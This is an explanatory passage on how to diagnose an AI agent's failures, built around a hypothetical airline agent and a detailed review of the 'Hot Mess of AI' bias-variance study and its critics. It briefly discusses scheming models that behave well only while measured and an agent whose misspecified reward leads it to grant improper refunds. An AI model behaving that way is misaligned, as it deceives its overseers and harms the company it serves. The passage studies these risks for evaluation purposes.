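A ratio of 1 would mean that errors are random, but a higher ratio can arise without false beliefs if some questions are harder than others. If a model always answers 90 easy questions correctly and guesses on 10 hard ones with a 50% chance of being right each time, its chance of erring on the second try is 50% after a wrong answer and about 2.6% after a right one, which gives a ratio of 19. The ratios of 3.0 to 10.7 found in the tested models therefore do not establish the paper's conclusion that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs. Checking whether a model gives the *same* wrong answer twice would be more informative.

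Repeating a request exactly can also make an error caused by its wording or format look like one the model would make however it was asked. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes questions that GPT-4.1 got confidently wrong for every person who ran them. But when the researchers shuffled the answer options for a smaller version of the model, its accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, so the position of an option apparently influenced some answers. The test had only 48 questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The airline should repeat its requests in different words as well as in the original ones.

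### Add matching data

If unfamiliar inputs are the cause, examples of the failing kind should help much more than the same number of ordinary examples. The airline could train one copy of the agent on 500 extra conversations about ferries and another on 500 about seat changes, then test both on new questions about ferries. If both improved equally, the match between training and use wouldn't explain the improvement. If neither improved, unfamiliarity would be a less likely cause, although 500 examples might have been too few.

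*Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) advises developers to fix errors with a shared cause by adding examples or revising a rule. This is good advice for removing errors, but a developer who does both at once won't learn which one worked.

### Rewrite the rule or the reward

A clearer rule should remove failures that come from incomplete instructions. The test compares an agent given the clearer rule with one whose instructions the airline has reworded without changing their meaning, because almost any rewording changes some answers. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) treats a large change in the pass rate after a small hint as a warning that the task itself may be unfair.

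If the agent keeps breaking a rule that it can state correctly, the instructions aren't the problem, but the training reward might be. To find out, the airline would have to retrain a copy with a reward that penalises unauthorised refunds, which is much more expensive than editing a page of rules. If the copy learned to respond to the penalty in other cases but still made the same refunds, that would count against the explanation that the goal was badly specified.

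### Shorten or check the steps

If task length causes the failures, an agent should handle each step correctly when it starts from a correct position, and fail only when the steps follow one another. An agent that misreads a fare rule even when reading that rule is its whole task has some other problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which programming agents repaired 58.9% of bugs when each repair started from a clean copy of the software, but 36.5% when each started from the code left by their earlier repairs.

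Replacing one step of a failed run and rerunning the rest can locate the step that caused the failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) points out that the step that carries out a harmful action, such as an improper refund, is usually not the step where the agent decided on it. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements turns the failure into a success, but this can also happen by luck. If an unchanged rerun succeeds 30% of the time, five reruns have an 83% chance of producing at least one success. The airline would therefore need to compare the edited runs with the same number of unedited ones.

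Even an unedited rerun may not start where the airline thinks it does. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored 24 moments in a simulated task whose tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same moment always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the program's place in its sequence of random numbers, and once the researchers included it, every copy matched the original run.

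### Enlarge the model and change nothing else

If the scaling explanation is right, a larger model with the same training data and post-training will fail less often on the same requests, though each increase in size will help less than the last. If a type of failure is equally common at every size, more scale alone probably won't remove it. If a simple rule removes the failure from the small model, the airline didn't need a larger model to fix it, even if a larger one would also have worked.

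Outsiders can seldom run this test. Companies change the data, the training and the tools along with the size, so comparing last year's model with this year's can't isolate the effect of size. Families of freely downloadable models allow a better comparison, because developers release several sizes together. The airline would need at least three sizes to see whether the gains were shrinking.

None of these tests measures oversight, which affects whether anyone finds a failure more than whether it happens. The airline could test oversight by planting known mistakes among the conversations its staff review. If reviewers caught nearly all of the planted mistakes and the same failures still came back, poor detection wouldn't explain why.

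### An audit of the 100 failures

Suppose the airline now works through its 100 failures, keeping each change in place while it tests the next, and no change breaks anything that worked.

| Change | Failures it removes | Failures left |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the grading | 20 | 80 |
| Repeat each request and take a majority vote | 30 | 50 |
| Add matching data | 25 | 25 |
| Write a clearer rule | 15 | 10 |
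| Shorten the steps | 5 | 5 |

The first 20 were not failures, so the agent's true success rate was 92% if all 900 passes were deserved. The last 5 might come from missing facts, a flawed reward or a cause nobody has thought of, and the airline could try a larger model on them.

The number of failures credited to each cause can depend on the order of the tests, so unfamiliar requests may not have caused exactly 25. Suppose 10 of the 30 failures that voting removed were questions about ferries. The agent was unsure of the ferry rules and usually but not always answered these questions correctly, so matching data would have removed those 10 as well. Suppose too that 6 of the 15 failures credited to the clearer rule needed two changes, because a rule about ferry refunds was useless until the agent had learned to recognise a ferry booking.

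| Order of the tests | Voting | Matching data | Clearer rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, data, rule | 30 | 25 | 15 | 70 |
| Rule, data, voting | 20 | 41 | 9 | 70 |
| Average over all six orders | 25 | 33 | 12 | 70 |
| Each change alone | 30 | 35 | 9 | 74 |

Matching data can be credited with removing either 25 or 41 failures, even with the same agent and requests. Tried separately, the three changes remove a total of 74 failures, more than the 70 they remove together. The separate total is higher because it counts the first 10 ferry questions twice, since two of the changes each fix them alone, though it leaves out the 6 failures that need two changes at once.

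Epidemiologists have long had this problem with diseases that have several causes. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* gives the example of chronic cough, where smoking accounted for 41.2% of cases and smoking and workplace dust together for 51.2%. If smoking is counted first, dust gets only 10.0%. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, show that the causes' shares add up to the same total in every order, and describe how to average each cause's share over all orders. Shah divides the blame among the steps of an agent's task in a similar way, and Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, do the same for distribution shifts that happen at once.

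The average is a fair way to divide credit, but it may not be what the airline needs. If voting is already running, it is more useful to know how many additional failures matching data would remove, which is 25 rather than 33. Calculating the average also requires testing every combination of changes, counting none and all. The number of combinations rises from eight for three changes to 1,024 for ten.

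### Bias, variance and the Hot Mess study

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied the repetition test on a large scale. They wanted to know whether advanced AI will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal consistently. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that repeats on every attempt, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. The study's main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by error. It ranges from 0, when all the error is bias, to 1, when all of it is variance.

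The measure has a simple meaning for a request that the agent either passes or fails. If the chance of success is *p*, then

error = 1 − *p*, bias² = (1 − *p*)², variance = *p*(1 − *p*)

Dividing the variance by the error leaves *p*, the chance that a failed attempt would succeed on a retry. An agent that fails every gift-card refund and no other request has an error-incoherence of 0. One with a 10% chance of failing on any request scores 0.9.

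The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real programming problems, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. They collected at least 30 samples per question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they used ten sets of worked examples and three attempts with each, so the variance on those questions includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as chance. They scored programming by the unit tests a solution passed, and multiple-choice answers by a version of the split based on KL divergence.

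Across all the tasks and leading models, variance made up a larger share of the error as models reasoned longer or took more actions. To see the effect of model size, the team sorted general-knowledge questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On easy questions their remaining errors became more consistent, while on the hardest questions variance's share stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. Bias shrank with size at about the same rate in all groups, but variance shrank much more slowly on the hard questions.

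In a more artificial experiment, the researchers trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The models seemed to learn the correct target before they learned to reach it reliably.

Averaging several answers had the effect that theory predicts. With 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question, the team found that averaging *E* of them divided the variance by *E* and left the bias alone:

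error = bias² + variance / *E*

If bias² is 0.04 and variance is 0.16, a single answer has an error of 0.20, the average of four answers has an error of 0.08, and the average of 32 has an error of 0.045. Averaging more answers can't bring the error below 0.04, because it doesn't reduce bias.

### What the critics dispute

Many readers objected to the word "incoherence". The LessWrong essay *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent by this measure, even though it would rarely make a mistake. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent. It also calls the results on model size mixed at best, and says they can't support forecasts about superintelligent systems. One of the paper's authors conceded in the comments that the term had confused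 people and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency", which is much clearer.

Another critic thinks the link with length may reflect the difficulty of the questions, because models reason longer about harder ones. The team had anticipated this by splitting each question's answers into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half had a larger share of variance at similar accuracy. The critic replies that on many questions a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support several, whichever model is answering.

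The study's own results give some support to that doubt. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets, variance's share of the error fell slightly for every model but Sonnet 4. It should have risen if longer reasoning by itself made errors less consistent. Perhaps models tend to reason for longer on attempts where they are already unsure. *Latent Coherence* (2026) studies coherence in a different sense, which is whether models' probability estimates fit together. It likewise found that wording a question to draw out more reasoning did not change how coherent the estimates were.

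On a pass-or-fail score, variance's share of the error equals the chance that a retry succeeds, so harder tasks should lower it, if anything. That share rose on the programming problems, so it isn't quite right to call the result obvious on the grounds that harder tasks lead to more mistakes and mistakes vary.

A third critic argues that the measure combines failures that need different remedies. An agent may lose track of something it read long ago, never look up a fact it needed, or have all the facts and weigh them wrongly. To tell these apart, the critic proposes first repeating the crucial information just before the decision. If the failure persists, the second test gives the agent an explicit chance to ask for more information. A failure that persists through both tests is probably a fault in the agent's values or rules. The critic expects lost information to be the most common cause,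 but has not run the tests.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict the study by Hägele's team, but both findings can be true because they measure different things. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks, changing only whether written reasoning was on or off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the larger model on one mathematics test, the chance rose from 30% to 49%. Althoubi compares wrong answers only with each other, while Hägele's team also counts switches between right and wrong answers. A model that is right half the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake therefore has perfectly matching errors but an error-incoherence of 0.5. A developer who plans to rely on voting needs to know both findings.

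### Sohl-Dickstein's reply and the study's own warning

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's authors, replied to the essay at length. He accepted that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy and revised it, but defended the paper. He wrote that companies are working to reduce total error, and that the study is about what the remaining errors will look like. If they are mostly variance, a model that pursues a goal it wasn't trained for is unlikely to pursue the same goal in every copy and from day to day, which he considers a much better situation. He agreed that the effect of size is complicated and called the effect of task length extremely robust.

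The essay's writer wasn't persuaded, partly because a model hiding its aims would behave well while anyone was measuring it. Sohl-Dickstein answers that scheming would count as bias. That is true by definition, but only on tasks where the model acts on the scheme, and it is unlikely to do so on multiple-choice science questions.

Hägele and colleagues warn against reading their results as reassuring. They divide bias into how far the model departs, on average, from its training goal and how far that goal departs from what people wanted. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, which had clear right answers. They worry that this part would come to dominate where developers specify the goal badly, because a more capable model gets better at pursuing whatever its training rewarded. An airline agent that had learned to maximise customer ratings perfectly might grant every improper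 refund, with no variance.

The study also assumes that its answer keys contain no noise, so it counts errors caused by a wrong key as bias. It does the same with errors that occur because the model never learned a fact or has never seen that kind of question. Splitting errors into bias and variance shows how much error repetition and averaging could remove, but the airline has to run the other tests to learn what causes the bias.

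| Explanation | What it predicts | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | The same request sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails | Repeat it, in the same words and in new ones, and take a vote |
| Noise in the grading | The agent's answer was right, or the task was impossible | Have independent experts correct the key, and leave the agent alone |
| Distribution shift | Failures cluster in kinds of request that training hardly covered | Add matching data to one copy and equally many ordinary examples to another |
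| Badly specified goal | The agent does what its instructions or reward favour | Clarify the rule, then change the reward |
| Task structure | Each step succeeds alone, but the whole task fails | Start each step from a correct position, and compare with unedited reruns |
| Too little scale | Larger models fail less often, by shrinking amounts | Compare at least three sizes with the same data, training and requests |
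| Weak oversight | Reviewers miss the failures that keep returning | Plant known mistakes and count how many reviewers catch |
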